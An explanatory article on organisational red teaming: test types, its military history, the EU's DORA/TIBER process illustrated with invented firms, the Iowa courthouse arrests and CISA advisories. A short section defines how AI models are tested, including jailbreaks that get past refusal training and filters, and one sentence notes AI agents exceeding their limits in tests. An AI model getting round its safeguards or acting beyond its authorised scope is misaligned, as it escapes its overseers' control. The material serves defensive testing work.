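# Red teaming in security, and its use to test AI models for offensive cyber capability and willingness

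## What is red teaming, and how does it differ from other security tests?

Red teaming is the authorised imitation of an attacker to test an organisation's defences. The name comes from the war games of the Cold War, and computer security specialists later adopted it. The practice is now spreading to AI safety, as WTOP's *Red teaming* (2026) mentions in passing. There, the target is often an AI model instead of a company's network.

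The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a red team in its glossary as "a group of people authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" against the "security posture" of a whole enterprise. The wording comes from the 2022 edition of CNSSI 4009, a glossary for national-security computer systems. A red team aims to improve the enterprise's cybersecurity by demonstrating what a successful attack would lead to and what works for the defenders in the environment where they do their daily work.

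Red teams can do much the same things as criminals, but they have authorisation. The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is the European Central Bank's (ECB) rulebook for red-team tests, written mainly for banks and other financial firms. It allows for activities such as collecting employees' account and password data and sending people into the firm under a false identity, so the ECB tells firms to get a legal analysis beforehand. The parties also write down the limits of the authorisation as rules of engagement.

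A red team imitates an adversary. It works out who would want to attack the organisation, what they would be after and how they usually work, then pursues the same goal with the same methods. Because the target is the whole organisation, the team may get in through a talkative receptionist or a badly written procedure as easily as through a software fault. The purpose is to improve security, so the findings include defences that held, and the ECB does not grade its tests as pass or fail.

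The defenders are called the blue team. NIST defines it as the group that protects an enterprise against mock attackers over a significant period, in realistic working conditions, while a neutral group referees. NIST also lists a second meaning of "blue team", which is a group of specialists who examine a customer's network and recommend repairs, often before a red team arrives.

### Five ways to test the same company

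Organisations buy several services that resemble red teaming, and sellers sometimes use the names interchangeably. The table compares the usual form of each.

| Test | Goal | Scope | Who knows | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | List known weaknesses | Every machine the scanner can reach | Usually the IT staff | A list of weaknesses with risk ratings |
| Penetration test | Show which weaknesses an attacker could use, and how far they lead | A named system or network, for a limited time | Usually the IT staff | A report on successful break-ins, with repairs |
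| Red-team exercise | Test prevention, detection and response against a realistic attacker | People, procedures and technology together | Only a few insiders, the control team | An account of the attack and of the defenders' response |
| Purple-team exercise | Improve detection and response by working through attacks jointly | Selected steps of an attack | Both teams | Better detection rules and a list of remaining gaps |
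| Tabletop exercise | Check plans, roles and decisions | A scripted scenario, in discussion only | Everyone in the room | Gaps in plans and responsibilities |

Marlow Parts is an invented company with sixty employees that sells bicycle parts to shops through an ordering website. It keeps its accounts on an office server and pays an outside help desk to manage staff passwords. Marlow has five problems that its managers don't know about. An old file-transfer program on one server has a flaw that its maker made public two years ago. The ordering website reveals employees' user names, and its login page allows unlimited guesses. The help desk will reset a password for any caller who sounds plausible. The monitoring software detects strange logins at night but sends its alerts to a mailbox that nobody opens. Finally, no one has decided who may take the website offline in an emergency.

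A vulnerability scan would find the old file-transfer program, probably within the hour. The scanner sends messages to each machine, compares the responses with stored signatures of known weaknesses, and reports the matches. This is quick and cheap, but it finds only weaknesses that are already in the scanner's database. NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* explains that scanners also produce many false alarms, so someone with expertise has to interpret the results. Their risk ratings don't account for how a system is used. For example, a scanner may give a file server a poor rating for sending passwords unencrypted, even though the organisation runs it as a public server that uses no passwords.

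The more serious limit is that a scanner assesses each weakness separately. At Marlow it might report the leaked user names and the unlimited guesses as two low risks, even though an attacker could combine them to get in. NIST warns that several low ratings can leave the assessor "falsely confident", and recommends penetration testing as the more reliable way to judge weaknesses in combination.

In a penetration test, people attack the system. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes recommended security measures, explains that a vulnerability test only checks for known weaknesses, while a penetration test exploits them to see how far an attacker could get and which business processes or data would suffer. According to one of NIST's glossary definitions of *penetration testing*, most such tests look for combinations of weaknesses on one or more systems. Two testers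 with a week to spend on Marlow's website would very likely combine the user names and the login page to get into an employee's account and read the customers' orders.

Penetration testers might well miss the help desk, because they work under agreed constraints. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, a page on NIST's catalogue of security controls, lists time, resources and skills among these constraints. If Marlow's contract covers only the website, the testers won't telephone the help desk. A different contract could include it, since CIS says a penetration test may cover deception of staff and physical entry. The testers also wouldn't learn much about the unread mailbox, because the IT manager expects them that week and is watching the logs in person.

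A red-team exercise removes that advance knowledge. Suppose Marlow's most likely attackers are criminals who want to redirect its payments to suppliers. The red team adopts that goal, telephones the help desk, obtains a new password and logs in at night. Over several weeks it reaches the accounts server and shows, without moving any money, that it could have changed the suppliers' bank details. The monitoring software records the first login and sends an alert, but nobody reads it. Marlow learns that an intruder could stay for weeks without anyone responding, which it could not have learned from the scan or the penetration test.

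NIST, whose guide calls testing in secret "covert testing", says it costs more than open testing because testers must work slowly to stay unnoticed. Open testing is also less risky and more common, but covert testing gives a better picture of everyday security because the administrators are not on their guard. The ECB requires at least twelve weeks of active testing and treats one test every three years as normal. It designed the framework for institutions whose failure would hurt the financial system and whose security is already fairly mature, although a firm of any size may use it.

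Red teams also leave much unexamined. According to NIST, a covert test normally uses the most basic weaknesses that will get the testers in, and does not try to check every control or system. The red team at Marlow got a password from the help desk and never needed the old file-transfer program, so its report would not mention that program. A manager would be wrong to conclude from the omission that the program was secure. The ECB describes its own tests as snapshots and warns against treating them as comprehensive assessments.

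The line between a penetration test and a red-team exercise is not firm. CIS distinguishes them by focus, since a red team copies the methods of a specific attacker or class of attackers. The ECB puts more weight on scope, because penetration tests often look at a single system in isolation and leave out the full course of an attack on the whole firm. NIST's catalogue, which the Aerospace Corporation's *CA-8(2)* reproduces on this point, classes red-team exercises as an enhancement of penetration testing. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires "threat-led penetration testing", which financial firms can carry out through what the ECB calls a red-team test. Because the terms overlap, a reader of a test report learns more from what the testers could touch, whom they were imitating and which of the defenders knew than from the label.

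A purple-team exercise gets its name from combining the red and blue teams. The *ART Purple Team Guide* (2026) from De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, describes the procedure. The teams first agree on what they want to learn and which systems are in scope. The red team then replays its attack step by step and explains its methods, while the blue team tries to detect each step and adjusts its detection rules as it goes. The teams list whatever they cannot fix on the spot for the later repair plan. The exercise takes a day in its shorter version and usually two or three days in its longer one.

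At Marlow, the red team would repeat its night-time login with the IT manager present. Together they would find the alert in the forgotten mailbox, redirect alerts to the IT manager's phone, and log in again to check that one arrives. This is probably the fastest way to fix the problem, but it doesn't show whether the IT manager would respond unprompted to a real alert at three in the morning. For that reason, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) doesn't allow joint work to replace the secret phase. It allows limited joint work during that phase as a last resort, for example when the blue team has discovered so much that secrecy can't be restored and the test would otherwise end early.

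A tabletop exercise involves no attack. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's planner's handbook, CISA (2021), defines it as a facilitated discussion of a scripted scenario in an informal setting. Carey-Smith (2024), in *Tabletop Exercises*, quotes a NIST definition in which staff talk through their roles and responses in an emergency while a facilitator asks questions. The discussion is usually about policy and strategy. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US disaster-relief agency FEMA, recommends such discussions for teaching people an existing plan or developing a new one.

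Marlow's director, IT manager and head of sales might discuss a scenario in which criminals have locked the ordering website on a Saturday morning. Within ten minutes, they would discover that each of them thought one of the others had the authority to take the site offline, which the technical tests were unlikely to reveal. But a discussion can only test what the participants believe about their systems. When the facilitator asks how the company would learn of the attack, the IT manager wrongly answers that the monitoring software would send an alert, and everybody writes that down.

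NIST advises organisations to combine techniques because no single one gives a complete picture. The order matters too. A firm in Marlow's condition would get more for its money from a scan and an afternoon's discussion than from a red team, which would spend weeks confirming that its neglected network is easy to enter. Red teaming is worth the cost once a firm has made the obvious repairs and needs to know whether its people, procedures and technology work together under attack.

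### From war games to computer networks

The "red" in "red teaming" stood for the Soviet Red Army. According to an interview in The Parallax's *Why cybersecurity’s future may be in the hands of the devil’s advocate*, the term dates from the 1960s, when analysts at the Pentagon and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, used war games to study an opponent they had incomplete information about. One group played the enemy and looked for moves that the planners on its own side had overlooked.

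Eligible Receiver 97, a US military exercise held in June 1997, extended red teaming to computer networks. A red team from the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, played hostile forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba trying to pressure Washington into changing its policies. The team used ordinary commercial equipment and software tools that anyone could find on the internet. Much of what the public knows about the exercise comes from documents that Martelle (2018) presented in *Eligible Receiver 97* for the National Security Archive, a non-governmental research group at George Washington University.

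The scenario began with attacks on power grids and emergency telephone lines in eight American cities. The red team then attacked the military's telephone, fax and computer networks, first at Pacific Command and then at the Pentagon. The declassified documents also describe mock hostage-takings at satellite tracking sites and a staged hijacking of a ship at sea, physical elements that earlier accounts had left out. The red team got into Defense Department networks and seriously degraded the military's means of command. Its chief targeting officer, Keith Abernethy, said afterwards that the blue team was on the run by the third day and that his side had used only about 30% of what it could have.

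The exercise also exposed a nontechnical problem that a vulnerability scanner could not have found. A Marine Corps general who observed the exercise reported that participants had trouble telling a crime from a directed attack, and so could not decide whether the military or the police should respond. In December 1998 the Defense Department set up its first joint command for defending computer networks, a forerunner of today's US Cyber Command.

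The exercise was only one reason for the new command. A real series of intrusions, known as SOLAR SUNRISE, followed within months and pushed the government in the same direction. The account of a blue team on the run comes from the red team, so it may overstate the victory. Martelle found that Michael Sare, who led the red team, had requested the release of the documents, and that he and Abernethy had campaigned for years to make the story better known. Parts of the record were still blacked out when Martelle wrote. The National Security Archive posted the exercise's final observation report in 2021.

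Outside computer security, the term still has a broader meaning, in which a red team challenges an organisation's assumptions and plans and may never break into anything. *Friendly Fire* (2015), the Foreign Policy Research Institute's review of a book on red teaming by the security writer Micah Zenko, compares such teams to the devil's advocate, whom the Catholic Church appointed from the 13th century to argue against candidates for sainthood. *Red Team* (2015), the McChrystal Group's notice of the same book, counts "alternative analyses" as red teaming, along with simulations and attempts to find vulnerabilities. At Marlow, such a red team might ask why an outside firm should hold the keys to every employee's account.

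A red team that works by argument alone can be useful, but it produces a different kind of evidence from one that breaks in. A team that has reached a company's accounts server can show the director the suppliers' bank details on a screen, while a team that has only argued depends on the director's willingness to listen. This is why the interview in The Parallax puts the support of "the boss" first.

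### Terms for testing AI models

A language model is an AI program that continues text. Its developer adjusts billions of numbers inside the program until it is good at predicting which fragment of text comes next in an enormous collection of writing. Further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. Because the collection includes computer code, the model also learns to write code and learns a good deal about how software fails.

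A model usually picks each fragment of text partly at random from the likely options, so the same request can produce a good answer one time and a poor one the next. A single attempt is therefore weak evidence, and testers normally report results as rates over many attempts.

By itself, a model only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools and memory and lets it work in steps. Suppose Marlow's IT manager wants to know whether the website still reveals user names. The scaffold sends the model the task and a description of the tools it may use. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. This continues until the model gives its answer or the budget runs out. A model working in this kind of loop is called an agent. Its performance depends on the scaffold as well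 as the model, because a model without the right tool or enough steps can fail at a task it could otherwise do.

A model's safeguards are the measures developers use to try to prevent misuse: refusal training, filters, account monitoring and rules about who gets access. Refusal training rewards the model for declining harmful requests. Because the model learns a tendency rather than a fixed list of forbidden subjects, it may refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another. Filters are separate programs that check what the user sends or what the model writes and block whatever they classify as dangerous, so they can stop a harmful answer even when the model doesn't refuse.

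A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give help that it was trained to refuse. A jailbreak that overcomes the refusal training can still fail if a filter blocks the request or the model's answer.

Testers measure a model's capability and willingness separately because a model may refuse a task it can do or agree to one it can't. Capability is what a model can do when its safeguards are off and it has suitable tools and budget. Willingness is how often a model gives the requested help instead of refusing, under stated conditions.

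## How does an organisation run a red-team exercise?

A full red-team exercise at a large firm can take more than a year from the first letter to the repair plan, of which the attack may take only three months. The most detailed public model is the EU's system for testing financial firms, which is based on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in application since January 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) adds a procedure with deadlines. The ECB's TIBER-EU framework, which dates from 2018, covers the same ground with more practical advice. The ECB (2025) reminds the large banks it supervises that only DORA and the Commission's regulation are legally binding, so they take precedence over the framework.

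Article 26 of DORA requires selected firms to run a test at least every three years, although a supervisor can ask a particular firm to test more or less often. The European Commission selects systemically important banks, the largest payment firms, major exchanges and large insurers, among others. An authority can exempt a firm whose size or risk doesn't justify testing. Each test covers several or all of the firm's critical functions and runs on its live systems.

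Tarn Payments is an invented company that handles card payments for Marlow Parts and thousands of larger shops. It has 900 employees and processed €180 billion in each of the past two years, which puts it above the Commission's €150 billion threshold for payment firms. The table shows the schedule of its test.

| Stage | Tarn's dates | Who decides | EU time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 1 February 2027 | The national authority | None |
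| Project plan and control team lead | 15 March | Tarn's board appoints the lead; the authority validates the plan | 3 months after notification |
| Scope | 10 June | The board, then the authority | 6 months after notification |
| Hiring | 25 June | The control team, unless the authority objects | Before testing begins |
| Threat intelligence and scenarios | 5 July to 6 August | The control team lead chooses the scenarios | None; usually 4 to 6 weeks |
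| Test plan | 9 to 27 August | The control team and the authority | None; usually 2 to 3 weeks |
| Active testing | 30 August to 3 December | The control team lead can suspend it | At least 12 weeks |
| Red team's report | 22 December | The red team writes it | 4 weeks after active testing |
| Blue team's report | 21 January 2028 | The blue team writes it | 10 weeks after active testing |
| Replay and purple-team exercise | 26 to 28 January | The control team | 10 weeks after active testing |
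| Summary and remediation plan | 7 April | The board answers for both; the authority approves them | 8 weeks after the authority accepts both teams' reports |
| Retest | September 2028 | Tarn | None |

### Written authority, and the arrests in Iowa

An exercise needs a sponsor whose permission covers everything the testers may touch. Under the EU rules, the authority's letter starts the process, but the firm's board gives the permission when it approves the scope. Tarn's board can authorise an attack on the firm's own offices, staff and servers, but Tarn needs the owner's written consent to include the data centre where it rents space. The ECB recommends writing the right to test into contracts with suppliers, which spares a firm from negotiating it during a secret project. Testers who lack permission from the right person may be committing a crime, even if their client has told them they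 have it.

Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn were arrested inside Iowa's Dallas County Courthouse in September 2019. They worked for Coalfire, a Colorado security company that the Iowa Judicial Branch had hired to test the security of the state's courts. The Judicial Branch's *Iowa Supreme Court hires law firm for independent investigation* dates an entry into the Polk County Courthouse to 9 September and the arrest to 11 September.

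De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) write in *De Mercurio and Wynn’s Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that they found a courthouse door unlocked late at night, closed it, got past it again and set off the alarm, then waited there for the police. By their account, six deputies and officers checked their identities and authorisation and told them they were free to go, but the sheriff then arrived and sent them to jail. Two nights earlier, at the Judicial Branch's own building, a state trooper had supposedly checked their authorisation and let them carry on, although the Associated Press (2019) reported that they had entered that building undetected.

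The contract had several faults, which came out at a hearing about three weeks after the arrests. According to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019), the Judicial Branch did not control the courthouse. The building also housed county offices, and the sheriff was responsible for its security. Nobody had told the county about the test. The Judicial Branch had told Coalfire in 2015, under an earlier contract, that it didn't control county courthouses, but may not have repeated this in 2019. Coalfire drafted the new contract, and the Judicial Branch's lawyers never reviewed it.

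The two sides also understood the work differently. The contract allowed lockpicking and, according to the Associated Press, seemed to provide for break-ins at named courthouses. Court officials told the senators that they had expected milder tests, such as a tester sitting down at an empty desk or following an employee through a staff door. The contract required the officials' approval for any test outside 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., and they knew of no such request. DeMercurio and Wynn maintain that the client specifically asked for covert entry after hours. An independent investigation found "disagreements and confusion" about the contracts, according to KGLO's *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse break-ins*, and the chief justice issued new guidelines for testing.

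After the arrests, a Judicial Branch employee telephoned the sheriff and asked him to release the men, but they were jailed anyway. The Judicial Branch had no authority over the building. Getting the county's consent and telling the sheriff in confidence beforehand would probably have prevented the arrests, and would have made the test safer. The sheriff of neighbouring Polk County told the senators that deputies who answer an alarm assume a crime is under way, so his office would normally expect notice of a test.

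DeMercurio and Wynn faced a burglary charge that carried up to five years in prison. The following January, Coalfire announced in *Cybersecurity Testing Team Exonerated after Iowa Arrests* (2020) that the county attorney had dismissed the trespass charges against them. They sued for wrongful arrest and defamation, and the county settled for $600,000 more than six years after the arrests (Goodin, *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*, 2026). Because a settlement is not a ruling, it leaves open whether the contract covered a night-time entry into a county building, although both men regard it as proof that their work was authorised.

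Tarn's testers plan to enter one of its offices, so each carries a signed letter with two phone numbers that someone answers at all hours. Tarn's lawyer checks who owns the building and who guards it. She tells the landlord and a senior officer at the local police station which week to expect the attempt.

### The control team and the scope

The board appoints a control team lead, who forms the control team and runs the exercise day to day. The European Commission wants this team to be as small as possible and its members senior enough to reach the board. Tarn's control team has five people: the operations director as lead, her deputy, the chief information security officer, the manager of the payment platform and the lawyer. Everybody else at Tarn belongs to the blue team, including its two in-house penetration testers.

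At least one member of the control team has to hold a job in which they hear about security alarms. The ECB recommends including trusted people from the top of the chain for reporting security incidents. At Tarn this is the chief information security officer, whose approval the analysts need before they shut anything down. Without someone in that position, the blue team could discover the attack and call the police before the control team knew.

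NIST calls the neutral referee of an exercise the white team. The EU divides this job between a control team and a test manager. The control team belongs to the firm being tested and is responsible for the risks, so it isn't neutral. The authority therefore assigns the test manager and at least one alternate. They examine the main documents and can refuse to recognise the test if the firm breaks the test's secrecy or cheats.

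The control team stays small to keep the test secret. Everyone involved refers to the test by a code name, and the control team must consult the test managers before telling any defender about it.

The control team next proposes which functions to test. DORA focuses on functions whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. The ECB considers ten such functions a sensible maximum for one firm. Tarn selects three: approving card payments, paying out money to shops, and storing the shops' bank details. For each one, the scope document names the supporting systems and sets "flags", the objectives the red team tries to reach. The payout flag, for example, is to prepare a payment of one cent to an account Tarn has opened for the test.

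If a firm skips this step, its red team will probably attack whatever is easiest to take over. The team may gain full control of the office network without showing the board whether an attacker could have stolen money. A firm may also be tempted to choose the systems it is proudest of. To limit this, the Commission requires the firm to give a written reason for every critical function it leaves out, and the board to approve the whole document.

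The scope limits the testers' targets more than their routes. The ECB allows them to move through any part of the firm's network to reach a flag. An attacker who wants to reach Tarn's payout system may well start with the canteen's booking page.

### Inside team, outside firm or both

The ECB strongly encourages organisations to use an outside firm, because employees get used to their own systems and stop noticing what is odd about them. Outsiders may also have more resources and more current skills. They are more independent too, since their careers don't depend on the manager whose defences they break, although a firm that embarrasses its client may lose the next contract.

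An internal team already knows the organisation, so it doesn't need weeks to learn how payouts work. It can also check a repair the day after somebody makes it. The ECB considers this knowledge a drawback too, because internal testers know which of their actions the firm's monitoring can detect. If they avoid every alarm because they helped choose the alarms, they haven't shown that an outsider could do the same. The ECB also warns that an internal team may be less open about what it did.

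Whether it is cheaper to hire an outside firm or employ testers depends mainly on how often an organisation tests. An outside firm quoted Tarn €350,000 for the whole exercise, and employing three experienced testers would cost about as much every year. For one large test every three years, the outside firm is much cheaper. A bank that wants some part of its network attacked every month would find its own team cheaper, as long as it could keep the team busy.

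A mixed team can combine inside knowledge with an outsider's judgement. The ECB recommends that a firm using its own testers add at least an experienced red-team manager from outside. But the European Commission counts any mixed team as internal, so a mixed team doesn't meet a firm's duty to use outside testers.

Article 26 of DORA requires external testers for every third test. Article 27 allows a firm to use internal testers only with the authority's approval. The Commission also requires an internal team to have a lead and at least two more members, all of whom have worked for the firm or its group's IT provider for the previous 12 months. The firm must train them, have a written policy on their suitability and conflicts of interest, and ensure that assigning them to the test doesn't weaken its everyday defences.

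The ECB's framework is stricter and accepts internal testers only in exceptional circumstances. The largest banks, those that DORA treats as significant, can't use internal testers at all. Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, also notes this restriction in *DORA*. Whichever testers an organisation uses, its threat intelligence must come from an outside company.

The Commission also requires outside testers to have a manager with at least five years' experience, two more testers with at least two years each, five references, and insurance against misconduct and negligence. In exceptional circumstances, a firm that can't find such people may hire others if it takes and records measures against the added risk. These requirements make the exercise more expensive, but a mistake by an inexperienced tester on a live payment system could cost much more.

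Neither the Commission nor the ECB specifies whom an internal red team should report to. The Commission leaves management responsibilities to the firm's policy. The ECB requires that no member belong to the incident team or do the blue team's work during an incident. The same reasoning applies to the team's manager. A red team that reports to the head of security monitoring has to report monitoring failures to the person who runs the monitoring and who also decides what goes into the report and the team's raises. A chief risk officer, or another executive who doesn't run the defences, is a better choice. The team still needs a working relationship with the defenders, who will carry out many of the repairs.

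Tarn hires an outside red team made up of a lead and three testers, and a different company supplies two intelligence analysts. Tarn saves its own two testers for the retest.

### Threat intelligence and the choice of scenarios

The intelligence analysts spend about a month studying Tarn from the outside, as an attacker would. They look for leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble Tarn's, employees' posts that reveal useful information, and ways into its buildings. They also profile the attackers the red team might imitate.

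The analysts have only a few weeks and must obey the law, while real attackers may prepare for months and ignore it. The ECB therefore advises firms to give the analysts some inside information, such as an overview of the systems in scope and examples of recent attacks, provided that an advanced attacker could have found it with more time. The ECB reports that firms learn more from a test when they share more, but the test then can't show how long an attacker would need to find that information.

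The analysts propose scenarios, and the control team lead chooses at least three. The European Commission requires the intelligence report to include one scenario that threatens the availability of a service, one that threatens the integrity of data and one that threatens the confidentiality of data. One of the chosen scenarios may be based on a possible future attack instead of a known threat. Tarn's lead chooses scenarios in which a gang stops card payments and demands a ransom, thieves redirect payouts, and a data broker copies the shops' bank details.

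If nobody does this research, the red team uses its favourite methods. Tarn might then spend fourteen weeks defending against an attacker who has no interest in payment companies, and the control team would have no good answer if the board asked why it should worry about the result.

### Rules of engagement and the starting point

The red team writes the test plan, which the control team and the authority must both approve. The plan contains the rules of engagement and lists the permitted and forbidden methods, the ethical limits on deceiving employees, the expected route to each flag, the schedule and the people to call. The European Commission forbids unauthorised destruction of equipment, uncontrolled changes to data, deliberate interruption of critical functions, attacks on systems outside the scope and unauthorised disclosure of the results. The ECB also forbids blackmail, threats and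 bribery.

Some of these limits need numbers before they are of any use at two in the morning. Tarn's testers must stop at once and telephone the control team if:

- more than one card payment in 200 fails over a period of five minutes, whatever the cause;
- they find traces of an intruder who isn't one of them;
- they reach a machine that belongs to a company which hasn't consented;
- a police officer or an armed guard challenges one of them;
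- they can't reach anyone on either emergency number within fifteen minutes during a risky step.

Only the control team lead can allow the testers to resume. The third condition exists because testers can exceed their limits by mistake, as AI agents have also done in tests. Without the first condition, a tester who saw payments failing would have to decide alone whether the problem was serious, while close to a flag and wanting to continue.

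The plan also sets where the attack starts. A team that starts outside the network has to get past the firm's outer defences and its staff, so it tests everything, but it may spend the whole exercise trying to get in. With assumed access, the team starts inside the network, as if an earlier trick had worked. This saves weeks and focuses the test on whether the firm notices an intruder, but it does not show how hard it is to get in.

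In the EU model, the testers start outside the organisation's systems, and the control team can help if they get stuck. This help, called a leg-up, is usually access to a system or information about one. The test plan lists possible leg-ups and sets deadlines for them. The ECB rules out giving the testers direct access to a flag or turning off a security control for them. The control team must record each leg-up, because a reader who doesn't know about it would misjudge the result.

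### The attack, and what happens when the defenders notice

Tarn's red team begins on 30 August by sending false invoices to employees in the accounts department. One of them opens the attachment, but Tarn's software blocks the attack. A tester follows a delivery driver into an office but finds no unlocked computer. The team still has no foothold on 24 September, the deadline in the test plan. With the test manager's approval, the control team gives the red team an ordinary employee's laptop and account.

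The testers report to the control team and the test manager at least once a week. The ECB also recommends daily contact, especially during critical phases, and requires the testers to log everything they do. Tarn's control team can read this log at any time.

On 12 October, an analyst in the monitoring centre notices that the laptop's account is opening files on a payout server at two in the morning. His report reaches the chief information security officer, who compares the time and the machine with the red team's log, finds a match and says nothing. The analysts disconnect the laptop, which is what Tarn wants to see. Then the shift leader proposes taking the whole payout system offline and calling the police.

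The control team has to step in here. The European Commission lists the blue team's actions among the risks of a test, since defenders who believe an attack is real can disrupt a critical service as badly as an attacker could. The chief information security officer tells the shift leader that she will contact the police herself and wants the payout system to stay up. Both instructions are plausible for someone in her job, so they don't reveal the exercise. If Tarn had nobody in that position, the exercise would have left thousands of shops without their money that day.

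The control team then proposes a way to continue, and the test manager approves it. The red team works on the ransom scenario for two weeks and returns to the payout system with a different account. The report will credit the blue team with the detection.

If no story will persuade the defenders that the attack is real, the control team can fall back on limited joint work with them, but only with the authority's agreement. In "catch-and-release", one of the methods the Commission describes, the testers carry on after each detection. Time spent this way counts towards the twelve-week minimum.

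Tarn has another alarm on 9 November, and this time the red team's log contains no matching action. The control team lead suspends the test. The blue team investigates for four days without interference and traces the alarm to a supplier's badly configured backup program. The suspension still leaves enough time for testing because Tarn planned fourteen weeks of active testing, two more than the minimum. Without a reliable log, the chief information security officer might have mistaken a real intruder for her own testers and told the analysts to relax.

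By 3 December the red team has prepared the one-cent payment and copied a false record from the store of bank details, but it hasn't found a way to stop card payments. It reached those two flags after the leg-up, so the test shows what a dishonest employee could do, or a thief with a stolen laptop and its password, but not whether an outsider could get that far unaided.

### Clean-up, replay and reports

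The control team lead tells the blue team about the test on 6 December. The testers then have to undo their work, because a real attacker could use any access they leave behind. They remove any hidden ways in and other software they installed, shut down the channels they used to control it, tell Tarn which accounts they took over, and securely delete the passwords they collected. The clean-up plan must also cover backups, because restoring one from October may bring back the testers' software.

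The ECB would prefer the clean-up to wait until after the replay, so that both teams can examine the traces in place. For Tarn, this would mean leaving working back doors on a payment system for almost two months. As a compromise, Tarn has the testers shut down the control channels immediately but leaves the disabled files where they are until January.

The red team's report lists the flags the team reached and missed, the routes that worked and those that didn't, every leg-up, every departure from the plan and the cause of each successful step. The blue team then writes its own report, going through the red team's steps and recording what it detected, with log entries as evidence. Together, the reports show where the attack was visible and nobody reacted. Because they would also be very useful to an attacker, the ECB calls for strict control of who sees them. This is one reason why CISA's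 published assessments of other organisations are valuable to outsiders.

In the replay, the two teams go through the attack step by step. They discuss what the blue team saw, what it could have seen and what the red team would have done with more time. At Tarn, the replay shows that the monitoring software had flagged the second account three times, each time as a minor alert. The analysts explain that they get about 400 minor alerts a day and read perhaps thirty. The red team couldn't have known this, and had attributed the failure to a missing detection rule in its report. Without the replay, Tarn would have bought another rule and added to the alerts, most of which already go unread.

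Over the next two days, the teams hold a purple-team exercise to test what the attack left untested. They try the ransom scenario again, starting from a point inside the payment network that the red team never reached. They use a copy of the system so that the exercise can't cause real card payments to fail.

### Remediation and retest

The control team writes the remediation plan, and the board is accountable for it. For every finding, the European Commission requires a description of the shortcoming, its root cause, the proposed repair with its priority and expected completion date, and the staff responsible. The plan must also give the risk of not fixing the problem and, where relevant, the risk of the repair itself. Tarn can fix a critical weakness sooner, because the ECB lets the control team begin such repairs during the attack, in close consultation with the test manager, if this would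 cause little disturbance to the test and its secrecy.

Firms are most likely to get the root cause wrong. The red team prepared its payment using the account of an employee who had moved from payouts to marketing two years earlier. She still had her old permissions because nobody reviews permissions when an employee changes jobs, and a search found 61 other people in the same position. Tarn could remove her permissions in a minute and close the finding, but that would not fix the cause. The plan therefore makes the head of personnel responsible for a permissions review at every transfer. It also requires a second employee to approve any change to a payout.

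Once the authority has approved the summary and the plan, it issues an attestation that the firm ran the test according to the rules. Authorities in other EU countries can rely on this attestation instead of demanding their own tests. It does not certify that the firm is secure, and it lists any critical functions that were in scope but that the test didn't cover.

The Commission requires expected completion dates for repairs but doesn't schedule a retest, and the next full exercise may be three years away. Until somebody repeats the attack, a firm knows only that an employee has marked the task as done. In September 2028 Tarn's own two testers spend three days following the red team's route again from an ordinary laptop. The old permissions are gone, and the system won't change a payout without a second approval. The analysts now get about 90 minor alerts a day and read all of them, except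 on Sundays, when only one analyst is on duty.

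## What do red-team exercises find, and when do they fail to improve security?

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sometimes publishes advisories describing its red team's exercises, without naming the targets. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that it first did so in 2023 and has rarely done so since. Four of these advisories cover five organisations. The red team got far into all five networks, although one organisation, a water utility, had to let it in. The utility's defenders were also the only ones who interrupted the attack without a prompt from CISA.

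### Five months inside a federal agency

In early 2023 CISA's red team began imitating a foreign state's hackers against a large US civilian government agency. The team started outside the network, and the defenders had no warning. CISA reported in 2024 that the team got in through a public web server with a known flaw, which the agency had left unrepaired for three months. The team took over one part of the network, but it had no passwords for the separate Windows network that held the staff's computers.

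The team therefore also sent phishing emails, which trick the recipient into opening a harmful file or link, to employees who regularly deal with the public. One of them opened the file. The team then found a list of passwords left by a former employee on a shared drive. Some belonged to powerful accounts whose passwords nobody had changed in more than eight years. The team used these to take over the whole Windows network. It then reached a computer at another federal organisation through settings that made the organisations' networks trust each other.

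After five months the team told the agency's security operations centre, the office that watches for attacks, what it had been doing. Several people had seen parts of the attack, although CISA describes the whole period as undetected. Security software had blocked some of the team's tools, but the analysts didn't check its alerts every day. System administrators spent weeks looking into strange behaviour on the servers without telling the security operations centre. The red team watched them and moved its tools. Forensics staff wrote a report on the break-in at the web server but didn't work out how far the intruders had spread.

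The agency's experience with other red teams may have made its detection worse. Its defenders were used to catching internal red teams that worked in particular ways. CISA's team worked differently and avoided nearly all of their detection rules. The ECB worries that internal testers also adapt to the defenders, by learning which alarms to avoid.

CISA recommended dividing the network into sections, adding several layers of protection, and recording normal traffic and logins so that unusual behaviour stands out even when the attacker's tools are new. The red team then spent three months working with the defenders, but held back the exact traces of its attack so that they would have to develop their own ways of finding it. CISA reports faster responses to known techniques but gives no times. The tested agency also removed more than 30% of its service accounts, which are used by programs rather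 than people, and rebuilt groups of servers that were beyond repair.

The team told its contacts at the agency about the web server's flaw soon after getting in, but the agency took over two weeks to install an existing update. In about the same time, working attack code for it became public. CISA found that an unknown third party had exploited the flaw.

### An entrance left by an earlier test

The other 2024 advisory, CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, covers a test of about three months that a critical-infrastructure organisation had requested. The red team again started from outside, with no prior knowledge of the organisation's technology, and sent tailored phishing emails to 13 people. One recipient ran two harmful files, but security software that the team didn't know about stopped both.

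The team then found a hidden page on a public web server that let anyone who knew of it run commands on the server. The page had probably been there since the organisation invited outsiders to look for flaws and report them. Tarn's clean-up plan is meant to deal with this risk. From the server, the team collected passwords and digital keys that employees had stored in shared folders. Within a week the team had spread to several other servers, and after about two weeks it controlled the Windows network.

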